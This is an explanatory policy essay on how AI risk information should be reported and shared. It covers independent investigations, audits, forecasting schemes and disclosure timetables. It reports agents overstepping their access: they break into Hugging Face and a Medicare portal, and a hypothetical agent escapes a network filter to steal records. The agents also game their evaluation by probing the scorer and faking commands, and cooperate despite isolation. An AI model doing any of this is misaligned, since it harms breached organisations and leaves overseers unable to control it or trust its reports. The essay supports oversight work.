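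Deployers are businesses that use a developer's model in their own products or operations. They see how it behaves with real customers and hear the complaints. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* includes companies, users and victims among those who could file reports. A deployer can usually publish what it sees unless its contract forbids it, but it has little desire to publicize faults in its own product. A reporting duty would therefore help most with harms spread across many deployers, each of which sees only a few cases. An agency would have to match these reports with the developer's to avoid counting an incident twice.

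Government institutes have advantages that private evaluators lack. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) lists the US government's access to classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers, but notes that the government lacks guaranteed access to models, the latest testing methods and the developers' own talent. An institute can disclose its own incidents, as the UK AI Security Institute did in July, but secrecy rules may stop it from sharing a finding that draws on intelligence. A duty to disclose such findings would need a way to remove the classified details and pass on the warning.

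Independent forecasters mostly work from public information and can already publish their estimates. Requiring them to do so would add little and might discourage some people from forecasting. But a forecaster who receives a developer's internal data is in the same position as an evaluator, so the same rules should apply.

### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face breach

After the breach, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings and the terms of access. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free credit to run OpenAI's models.

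On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehavior.

OpenAI also set the period, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The researchers agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes.

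According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had called for a broader investigation into whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehavior and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner.

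OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and in return the researchers could describe the terms of their access. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The researchers stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted.

Even on these terms, Wijk and colleagues changed the public account of the attack, which had been that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. They found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained them. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues also found faked commands in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small experiments.

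The researchers could also test whether OpenAI had given them enough data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The researchers then took 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to an agent in their data. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They could reach this conclusion only because OpenAI had chosen to invite them back.

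The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. Copies of Sol made up about 5% of the attacking agents, and the researchers could not rule out that Sol had misled them. They also could not question the model behind the other 95%, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

The investigation therefore provides good evidence of what the agents did but little evidence of how the company behaved. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that it remains an open question "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". A regulator deciding whether OpenAI had ignored warning signs in May would need to know this, but no outsider had permission to investigate it.

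### Required investigations and audits

GovAI recommends that the law require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which the EU's rules do not. It also recommends that the law make it easier to identify whose agent did something and specify which data developers must preserve. In the OpenAI case, resets of the agents' computing environments had erased small parts of many transcripts.

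Illinois has chosen regular audits instead. It became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

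Illinois SB 315 requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the auditor must have suitable expertise and none of the conflicts of interest specified in the law. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

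Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Cooley writes that it covers compliance with the whole act, but DLA Piper (2026) quotes the act as requiring an audit only of the section on frontier AI frameworks. The quotation is probably more reliable. If so, an auditor would have to check whether Larkfield had followed its own framework, including its procedures for handling incidents, but not whether it had reported every incident to the state.

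Khan similarly criticizes the annual audits that OpenAI proposed for federal law in June, because they would check whether a company followed its own framework but not whether its public reports were complete or its redactions justified. The Illinois audits seem to have the same limits if DLA Piper is right, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

| | Hugging Face investigation | Investigations GovAI recommends | Illinois audits |
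|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | OpenAI's invitation | A sufficiently serious incident or near miss | A yearly deadline, from 2028 |
| Main question | What the agents did and why | What went wrong and how to fix it | Whether the developer followed its framework |
| Who sets the scope | OpenAI and the researchers, by agreement | The law | The law |
| What others learn | A public report with OpenAI's redactions | Lessons shared across the industry | A public summary and redacted report |

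Audits and investigations would catch different failures. An audit in January might find that Larkfield had never tested the network filter around its agents, giving the company six months to test it before the July theft. If the filter had passed its tests and the agent still escaped, only an investigation would be likely to find out how. According to Mission Local, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required annual outside audits, but SB 53 omitted them.

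### Abaluck's automated inside forecasts

An investigation looks back at an incident. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes giving outsiders the access they need to look ahead. AI models would read a developer's internal records and estimate the chance of a disaster, and a high estimate would trigger regulation. The system would work as follows:

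1. A government agency, or a contractor working for it, builds several forecasting models from different frontier models.
2. These forecasters get read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier developer. They also take prices from public prediction markets into account.
3. Each forecaster separately estimates the chance of particular disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the developer continues as planned.
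4. A fixed rule combines the estimates into a headline figure. If it passes a threshold, the regulator pauses further frontier development and human auditors investigate.
5. Work resumes when the forecast risk of resuming has fallen and stayed down for a set period.

Abaluck wants each forecast to be as precise as a contract on a prediction market. In one example, the condition is that OpenAI deploys a future model, GPT-7, before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. The event is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029, with the model as a substantial cause.

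Human superforecasters would also give estimates, though less often, until the models had proved equally accurate. In Abaluck's analysis of ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasting, the best models do about as well as the median member of the public and worse than superforecasters. Inside information might close this gap, but nobody has yet shown that it does. Abaluck proposes first checking whether models with inside access can beat outsiders at predicting the release dates and test scores of unreleased models.

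The design protects trade secrets fairly well. The AI forecasters would run on secure computers with no outgoing connection, and release only probabilities and a sealed explanation for the regulator. Using them instead of human experts also avoids the risk that someone who has read confidential material will later work for a rival.

The system depends on complete records. If Larkfield's safety team discussed its March estimate only in person, the forecasters would have to infer the danger from test scores. Abaluck would use audits and heavy penalties to deter companies from hiding information, but he concedes that it may be impossible to stop AI models from hiding code themselves. A forecaster might also collude with the model it is assessing, so he would use a mix of forecasters and not tell developers which ones. Collusion seems less remote since the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents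 cooperated even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

The headline figure could understate the total risk if it is the highest of the separate risks, as Abaluck suggests it might be. With five independent dangers, each with a 3% chance, the headline figure would be 3%, but the chance that at least one happens would be 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. A 5% threshold would not trigger a pause, even though the total risk would be almost three times the threshold. Abaluck leaves the choice of threshold to later work.

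A pause would also leave the highest forecasts unscored, because they assume development continues. The regulator would have to judge forecasters mainly on less severe, more frequent events, as Abaluck recommends.

### The two-layer early-warning system

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) is concerned that someone may discover a danger without anyone acting on it. Mehta's proposal for AI systems that developers use internally borrows from the Basel III banking rules, which require banks to hold more capital when they take more risk.

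The first layer divides the work among finders, a government coordinator and defenders. Finders discover dangers and send the coordinator structured reports on dangerous capabilities, signs of lost control, security breaches and hidden flaws in a model's behavior. They include a developer's own evaluators, contracted testers, independent researchers and government evaluators. The coordinator ranks the reports by severity, looks for patterns across companies, and then passes each report to a group of defenders who specialize in hacking, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, or theft and sabotage.

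The defenders plan responses in advance, such as isolating a network, revoking access or correcting a deployed system. Suppose a tester at Larkfield reports in June that agents can get past a common network filter, and a tester at another developer reports the same flaw a week later. Neither company knows about the other's report, but the coordinator sees both and sends them to the hacking group, which can tell every developer using that filter to isolate its agents.

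The second layer sets the controls on each model, using three measures. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach into other systems, with A and R each between 0 and 1. Suppose Larkfield's unreleased model has C = 100, A = 0.9 and R = 0.02, with R low because the model runs in a closed environment. Its score, C × A × R, is 1.8. If an agent escapes and R rises to 0.5, the score becomes 45. The low score was right only as long as the closed environment worked. Mehta therefore sets a minimum R for very capable models and has the coordinator recalculate the score when a model's reach changes. However, the coordinator can recalculate only after someone notices the escape.

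The second measure counts the hours that experts spend attacking the model to find flaws, giving more weight to independent testers and those with better access. Mehta's provisional weights are 1.0 for full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for ordinary outside use. A fully independent evaluator who works 500 hours adds 500 to the total with full access, but only 100 with ordinary outside use. The third measure is a score from 0 to 1 for how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Poor results lead to tighter controls, including network isolation, limits on the tools a model can use and more frequent audits.

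Mehta identifies seven ways the system could fail and considers gaming of the measures the most structurally important. A developer could choose a flattering value for autonomy, much as banks chose favorable assumptions about their risks. Mehta would address this with standard scoring tables and outside audits. The government could also misuse the reports, for instance to punish a company it disliked, so Mehta would limit by law how it can use the data.

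The largest practical gap is legal authority. Mehta suggests sending the reports to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, and having them assessed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. Neither agency can currently require anyone to report an AI incident. The system would begin as a voluntary pilot, so a developer with something to hide could decline to join.

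Abaluck's forecasters might spot a danger that no employee had recognized, whereas Mehta's system depends on a finder filing a report. But defenders in Mehta's system can respond to a single weakness without stopping development, and a working version would not need AI forecasts to be more accurate than they are now.

### Whether developers would shut outsiders out

Both proposals need access that developers can now refuse. The main objection to a duty to publish is that developers would refuse access to anyone who had one. Wijk and colleagues provide some direct evidence for this. They had no duty to publish, and they stand by their conclusions, but they wrote that the possibility of discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators affected their judgment while they edited the report and negotiated redactions.

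A law that makes evaluators publish everything could leave the public knowing less if some developers stop admitting them. Suppose ten developers admit evaluators, who can publish 70% of their important findings. Under the new law, the public learns more only if at least eight of the ten developers keep admitting evaluators. If five do, the public gets 50% of the findings instead of 70%, and nobody independent examines the other five developers.

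The obvious reply is to make access a legal duty too. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong wanted investigators to have the same kind of access as the US National Transportation Safety Board, by legislation if OpenAI would not grant it. Illinois has already taken a step in this direction. According to BillTrack50's *IL SB0315*, the law's audit provisions provide for access. A developer there cannot lawfully avoid an audit by declining to hire an auditor.

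Two leading developers have proposed duties of this kind. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require developers to have at least one independent evaluator publish a review of their tests and risk reports. OpenAI's June proposal would require developers to submit models to CAISI for testing before release. These proposals do not bind either company, but they suggest that large developers would accept a requirement to give outside evaluators access, perhaps because their rivals would have to grant it too.

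The law can also remove smaller obstacles. Under an earlier text of the Illinois bill, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it. Larkfield could therefore give testers early access to a model without first publishing the report that the bill requires before deployment.

Even if a law compels access, a reluctant developer could still make that access useless. In Illinois the developer chooses its auditor, so an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. A state could reduce this problem by assigning auditors itself. A developer could also hand over only a narrow set of records. The Hugging Face investigators needed two further visits and a much larger set of transcripts, so a useful law would have to let investigators make follow-up requests.

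Government evaluators may lack the staff to use their access. Khan notes that under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The agency's capacity would therefore limit how well the requirement works. Because there are roughly five frontier developers to cover, she thinks government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

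The objection is strong where access is voluntary and much weaker where it is compulsory. As long as developers can refuse access, any duty on evaluators should be narrow, covering urgent threats to other people and little else. Once the law guarantees access, it can reasonably require evaluators to publish their conclusions and to state whether the developer removed anything important. Evaluators could still reserve sensitive details, such as the exact method of an escape, for an authority.

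## Who should receive forecasts and warnings

In both California and the EU, developers' reports go to a government office first. Neither SB 53 nor Article 55 of the AI Act requires a developer to contact the company whose servers its agent has entered. Whether that company learns of the intrusion in time depends on what the office may pass on and to whom. An Australian case from 2026 shows how long a warning can be delayed even when the developer sends it directly to the victim.

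### What each recipient could do

A regulator can compare companies and demand answers from them. A regulator that had received Larkfield's March memo could have asked which safeguards would be ready by September. Kolt and colleagues list four qualities a government recipient needs: secure systems, technical skill, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. An office without the skill or the authority would collect reports it could not use. Collecting reports also creates a security risk, because anyone who broke into the regulator's files would find every developer's weaknesses in one place.

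Legislators can change the law, so they need to know which failures keep recurring more than they need to know how one agent escaped. A security agency needs the details of the escape because it can compare the network addresses the agent used with attacks it has seen elsewhere, then warn hospitals or power companies that run the same software. A report is more likely to leak when more legislative offices hold it. Security agencies pose a different risk because they sometimes keep a software flaw secret so they can exploit it. The US government has a formal procedure for deciding when to keep a flaw secret.

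An incident warning lets other developers check whether their own agents have done the same thing. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government websites and found none, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Forecasts are more sensitive to share with other developers because of what rivals could learn from them, whereas an account of a failed network filter mostly helps rivals fix their own filters.

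The companies at risk can act most directly, and they often need little information to do so. The hospital billing firm needs to know when Larkfield's agent entered, which accounts it used and what it took, but not how Larkfield trained the model. Such a notice does little harm unless it leaks before other victims have protected themselves. But it is rarely obvious who should receive a forecast. In March, nobody could have named the billing firm as a future victim, so the memo could only have supported general advice to companies with ordinary networks.

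Publishing a report could help attackers copy a method if it is described too precisely, but it also informs most of the people able to find mistakes in a developer's account. Arnold and Llerena point out that much of the useful early analysis of the Hugging Face breach came from outside government. Academics, skeptics and employees of rival developers worked from the published facts and asked about missing details, such as how hard it had been to escape the test environment.

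### A report's path through California

If Larkfield's agent had shut down a hospital pump during the July attack and injured a patient, SB 53 would have required a report, because the developer's loss of control over its model would have caused bodily injury.

Larkfield would file through an online portal at the state's emergency office and could amend its report as it learned more. Members of the public can use the same portal confidentially, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so the hospital could file its own account. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the office to review a developer's report but lets it choose whether to review one from the public.

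The exemption from the public-records law appears to cover both reports, so a journalist could not obtain either with a records request. The hospital could still publish what it knew.

The emergency office or the attorney general may, but need not, send an incident report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity. The list of recipients leaves out other developers, foreign governments and the companies at risk. A second hospital with the same pumps would depend on one of the listed bodies to relay the warning. The office could perhaps issue a general alert without sharing the report, but this part of the statute does not mention alerts.

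Starting in 2027, the office will send the Legislature and the governor an anonymized annual report on incidents. The report must omit anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, and anything that another law prohibits the office from revealing.

Anonymity will be hard to preserve when the office has few incidents to combine. If it reviewed only one incident in a year, and newspapers had already covered an injury at a hospital, removing Larkfield's name would not hide its identity. The office would have to choose between an entry that readers could recognize and one too vague to help other hospitals.

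The summaries of risk from internal use are shared even less widely. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The clause on sharing covers incident reports and reports from certain employees, but it does not mention these summaries, and neither does the clause on the annual report. If Larkfield's June summary had described an agent getting past a network filter, state officials might have understood the danger but lacked clear authority to send the summary to the federal body that tests AI models.

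Arnold and Llerena call such restrictions in some state laws confusing, because assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security, and the federal government will usually lead the response to a national security threat. They also argue that a company spends most of the money when it produces the information, so a state that then keeps the document in one office with limited powers loses most of the benefit while still burdening the company.

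The best argument for the restriction is that companies will write more candidly for a small audience. That justifies choosing recipients carefully, but it hardly justifies excluding a federal agency with secure systems and better technical staff than the state has. A legislature could fix this by allowing one or two named federal bodies to receive the summaries under the same confidentiality terms. The state would still need people who could recognize an important summary. Ziosi and her co-authors include the sorting of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

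### The EU AI Office and Article 78

In the EU, a serious-incident report on a general-purpose model goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Article 78 of the AI Act requires them to protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as investigations and public and national security. They may request only the information they strictly need, and they must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it.

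The duty to delete could make it harder to check a developer's forecasting record, which requires keeping its old estimates for years. The Office could reasonably argue that it collected the estimates partly for this purpose, but it would be safer to say so when it requests them.

Article 78 leaves authorities freer to issue warnings than California's law does. Under its fourth paragraph, confidentiality does not affect the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. If Larkfield's agent had attacked a hospital in Lyon, the AI Office could have asked the French authorities to alert other hospitals with the same equipment without publishing Larkfield's report.

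The fifth paragraph lets the Commission and the member states exchange confidential information with a regulator outside the EU if the exchange is necessary and an agreement with that country guarantees adequate confidentiality. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this provision, because the AI Office may learn things that matter to American public safety before any American agency does. Without an agreement, the Office could probably still tell a foreign government that an agent had entered one of that government's servers, but it could not send the developer's confidential account of how the agent got in.

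These powers are optional, so the victim still depends on an official deciding to use them.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching Australian medical spending for an internal evaluation. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, it turned to a portal where researchers look up statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It broke in on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States) and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) recounts the incident, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

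The agent had found a way to make the server follow instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government complained mainly about how long it had waited to hear about the incident.

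| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| From the prime minister's office to the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to review billions of earlier agent runs. The Australian government had not noticed the breach. *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026), from the Japanese news site Mynavi News, reports that the government later asked a task force to examine, among other questions, why nobody had detected it.

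ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it spent the next 29 days "validating and investigating the facts". That is a poor reason for withholding a first notice, because Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, held the server logs and could have helped to establish those facts. OpenAI also had an easy opportunity to give notice when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles on 1 September, but Altman did not mention the breach, according to Mynavi News.

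The warning then took another nine days to reach the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI emailed it to a public inbox for tips about cybersecurity flaws at 2:42 on a Thursday morning. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. They started testing the claim on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, 15 September. Services Australia notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

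Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, told a parliamentary hearing in October that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their "technical counterparties", KBC reports. An inbox for tips suits a researcher who has found a flaw but not used it. In this case an agent had already used the flaw. The government also had to find out what the agent had taken, whether it had entered other systems and whether anyone had committed a crime, but the people responsible for those questions did not read that inbox.

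A law requiring notice within three days of discovery would have saved 26 days. A 24-hour emergency phone contact for developers in the Australian government might have saved most of the nine days, but neither measure would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI discovered the incident.

OpenAI has since changed its practice. Kwon said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. OpenAI now monitors training models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorized use of the internet. Kwon said this allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. The improvement is large, but it depends on company policy. Kwon also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

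Australia does not yet have such a duty. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that immediate reporting would become mandatory. But the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Legislation could follow in 2027. The government has not released the review's findings, so officials elsewhere who run similar portals cannot learn from them.

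### Telling the party that can repair a flaw first

Some secrecy about incidents is justified because a report can be an information hazard, and the danger grows with the level of detail. Reporting that an agent entered a billing firm helps no attacker. Naming the network filter that failed would show attackers where to look, and publishing the exact commands the agent used would let them repeat the attack.

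The software industry handles this problem with coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, which confirms the flaw, writes a fix and distributes it to users. The finder publishes the details once the fix is out or a deadline has passed. Without a deadline, a maker that feared embarrassment could leave its customers exposed indefinitely. The CERT Coordination Center, a clearinghouse for such reports at Carnegie Mellon University, normally waits 45 days, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90.

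An escape by an AI agent can call for two notices. Arnold and Llerena describe how OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw. Hugging Face needed to know about the break-in to its systems, and the maker of the flawed software needed to know about the flaw because every other company using that software was also exposed. A law that required notice only to the victim would not cover the software maker.

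AI also puts pressure on the usual deadlines. Cyber Daily reports that the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have warned that AI is shrinking the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation. The change is from days to hours, according to an Australian government advisory cited in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. Publishing a flaw before a fix exists has therefore become more dangerous.

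But waiting has also become more dangerous, because attackers with better tools are more likely to find the flaw on their own. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of this is 0.2% a day, or about one in six over 90 days. If AI raises the daily chance to 1%, the 90-day chance rises to 60%, and the maker would have to finish the repair in 18 days to bring it back to one in six. Deadlines set before attackers had AI may therefore now be too long.

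Delaying publication of a flaw until it is repaired works only if someone can make the repair. Once users have installed the repair, the details are much less useful to an attacker. No company can issue a repair for a pandemic virus, so if a test shows that a model can guide someone through making one, the details of how to do so stay dangerous after publication. The developer can add safeguards to its own model, but it cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded. For hazards like these, the right recipients may be a small number of specialists, with no date set for making the details public.

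### Differential disclosure

Kolt and colleagues extend the same idea beyond software flaws with a proposal they call differential disclosure, which matches each type of information to its recipients. In their appendix on cybersecurity, only government would receive a list of known flaws in the software a developer uses to build its models, or the locations of its data centers. Government, other developers and independent experts would all receive accounts of incidents in which a model broke into a network, and full reports on any theft of model weights. An incident report would describe what the model did without revealing its design, training methods, data or computing power.

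The information could also be divided among government agencies. A cybersecurity agency might receive evidence of hacking ability while a biosecurity agency receives evidence about pathogens. Kolt and colleagues also suggest removing the developer's name from the copies that go to competitors and experts, but not from the government's copy. They concede that readers may work out who the developer is from the tests described.

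The scheme reserves information for government mainly because competitors could profit from it, but commercial value is a poor guide to danger. Under the biology appendix, other developers and outside experts could receive results showing that a model can explain how to obtain or make a pandemic pathogen. Those results might greatly help a terrorist even if they had little commercial value. Kolt and colleagues expect the experts to have very secure systems, which reduces the risk, but it would still be better to restrict anything that a competitor could profit from or an attacker could use.

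The proposal also leaves out victims such as the billing firm, because it is meant to improve how developers manage risk and how governments regulate it. For the same reason, the public receives little beyond the technical reports that companies already publish.

### A timetable for one incident

A fuller scheme can include everyone able to act on the information by varying both when each recipient is told and what they are told. In the original July incident, Larkfield's agent copied patient records from the billing firm and probed two other companies. Suppose the agent had escaped through an unknown flaw in a widely used network filter. The times below are illustrative and count from when Larkfield discovers the theft.

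| Time | Recipient | What it receives | What it does not receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 6 hours | Billing firm and the two probed companies | Times of entry, accounts to lock, addresses to block | How the filter failed |
| Within 6 hours | Maker of the filter | Full details of the flaw | The victims' names |
| Within 24 hours | Regulator | What Larkfield knows and suspects, and whom it has warned | Nothing it asks for |
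| Within 48 hours | Security agencies | The flaw and the agent's technical traces | Larkfield's business plans |
| Within 1 week | Other developers | How the agent behaved and how to test for the same failure | Larkfield's name, the model's design, the exact commands |
| After the repair, or at 30 days | The public | What happened, the harm done and Larkfield's response | The exact commands, victims' names without their consent |
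| At 90 days | Legislators | A summary of this and similar incidents, with gaps in the law | Technical details |

Larkfield sends the first two notices itself, since going through a regulator would add delay. It should also telephone each recipient and ask them to confirm that someone responsible has read the written notice. In the Medicare case, asking for confirmation would have revealed within hours that the email was unread. The regulator's notice lists everyone Larkfield has warned, so that an official can spot a missing name.

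Other developers can protect themselves before the maker finishes the repair if they know that agents may attack the filter and that they should isolate it. They do not need the commands. If the repair takes longer than 30 days, the public learns about the theft but not which product failed. This deadline also limits how long Larkfield can use the repair as an excuse for silence. Legislators would learn about the theft when the public does, and would use the later summary to draft laws.

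The March memo would follow a slower schedule because nobody was yet under attack. The regulator could receive it within a few weeks and tell security agencies what capability to expect. The agencies could then advise companies with ordinary networks to strengthen their defenses by September, without naming Larkfield or giving its 60% estimate.

### Whether false alarms wear out trust

Early warnings based on partial information will sometimes be wrong. Suppose Larkfield warns ten companies and later finds that its agent entered only one of them. If each company spends $5,000 checking its logs, and the early warning saves the affected company $200,000, the warnings cost $50,000 in total and save four times that. At these prices, a warning is worth sending if it has more than a one in 40 chance of being right. But this assumes that companies keep responding to warnings, and a company that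 has had repeated false alarms may ignore the next one.

The best-known evidence on this problem comes from tornadoes. In the United States, roughly three in four tornado warnings are false alarms. This share, the false-alarm ratio, varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used a regression on tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to estimate whether similar storms killed or injured more people where the ratio was higher.

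An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%, depending on how the ratio was measured. The national ratio fell over the period, which reduced deaths by an estimated 4% to 11%.

The study measured casualties, not how people responded to warnings. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways the regression did not capture. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) asked about behavior directly in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, and found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took shelter. Most respondents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Self-reports are weaker evidence than deaths, so the effect of false alarms is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

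Even the larger estimates do not show that forecasters should warn less often. Simmons and Sutter found that longer notice before a tornado prevented about as many casualties as false alarms caused. The weather service therefore could not have reduced casualties by accepting more missed tornadoes to get fewer false alarms, or the reverse.

False alarms about AI incidents should do less damage than false tornado warnings, at least when the warnings go to particular companies. A tornado warning covers everyone in an area, most of whom the storm will miss. Larkfield can warn three named firms, and each can check its own logs within a day and tell Larkfield whether the warning was correct. The recipients are also security staff, who deal with uncertain alerts as part of their job, though they can only handle a limited number. The Australian Signals Directorate issued more than 4,400 warnings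 in a year, up 80%, according to an automated summary in The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026).

A developer can reduce the damage further by labeling each notice as confirmed or suspected and sending a correction when a suspicion proves wrong. The regulator could publish the share of suspected cases that were later confirmed. If that share were one in five, a security team would know that a "suspected" notice justifies spending an hour checking logs but not shutting down the network.

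Public risk forecasts are the most likely to be mistaken for false alarms. If a newspaper reported ten accurate forecasts of 20% as predictions that the events would happen, it would probably count about eight false alarms. Regulators that publish forecasts should therefore state them as probabilities, release them together on a fixed date, and show how earlier ones turned out. They should use the word "warning" only when people can do something specific to protect themselves.

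## Keeping, selling or limiting risk information

Owners of information about AI risk often set the terms on which they share it. A developer can keep a finding inside the company, forbid employees to disclose it, trade it with rivals or give it to chosen partners. A forecaster or insurer can sell its findings. These practices often have a reasonable purpose, but the information tends not to reach parties like the hospital billing firm in the Larkfield example.

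### Trade secrets and employees' promises

American trade secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors do not know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Larkfield's March memo would probably qualify, since a rival would like to know how well Larkfield's training was going. The protection has no fixed end date and does not depend on public benefit. The owner can lose the protection by revealing the secret to someone who has no duty to keep it confidential, so developers want confidentiality terms before they show anything to an outside tester or a regulator.

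Developers can redact what they publish, as OpenAI did with the outside investigators' report on the Hugging Face attack. Kolt and colleagues give four reasons a developer might withhold safety information, only the first of which concerns trade secrets: rivals could exploit it, it could damage the company's reputation, it could increase the company's legal liability, and competitors might not disclose as much.

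Employees usually sign confidentiality agreements, which prohibit them from revealing particular facts. A non-disparagement agreement prohibits criticism, even when it relies only on public facts, so it can cover forecasts that a confidentiality agreement would not. A former Larkfield employee who publicly estimated a 30% chance that the company's next model would cause a disaster might break such an agreement without revealing any secret.

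In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, which also forbade them to mention that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on AI governance and forecasting, declined to sign and said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company removed the terms and released most former employees from them.

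If Altman was right, OpenAI lost nothing by making a threat that may still have kept people quiet. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to stop using such agreements to prevent criticism about risk. Kokotajlo went on to lead the team behind *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast that is critical of how companies are developing AI. Someone who had signed the agreement might not have written it.

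### Forecasts and loss records for sale

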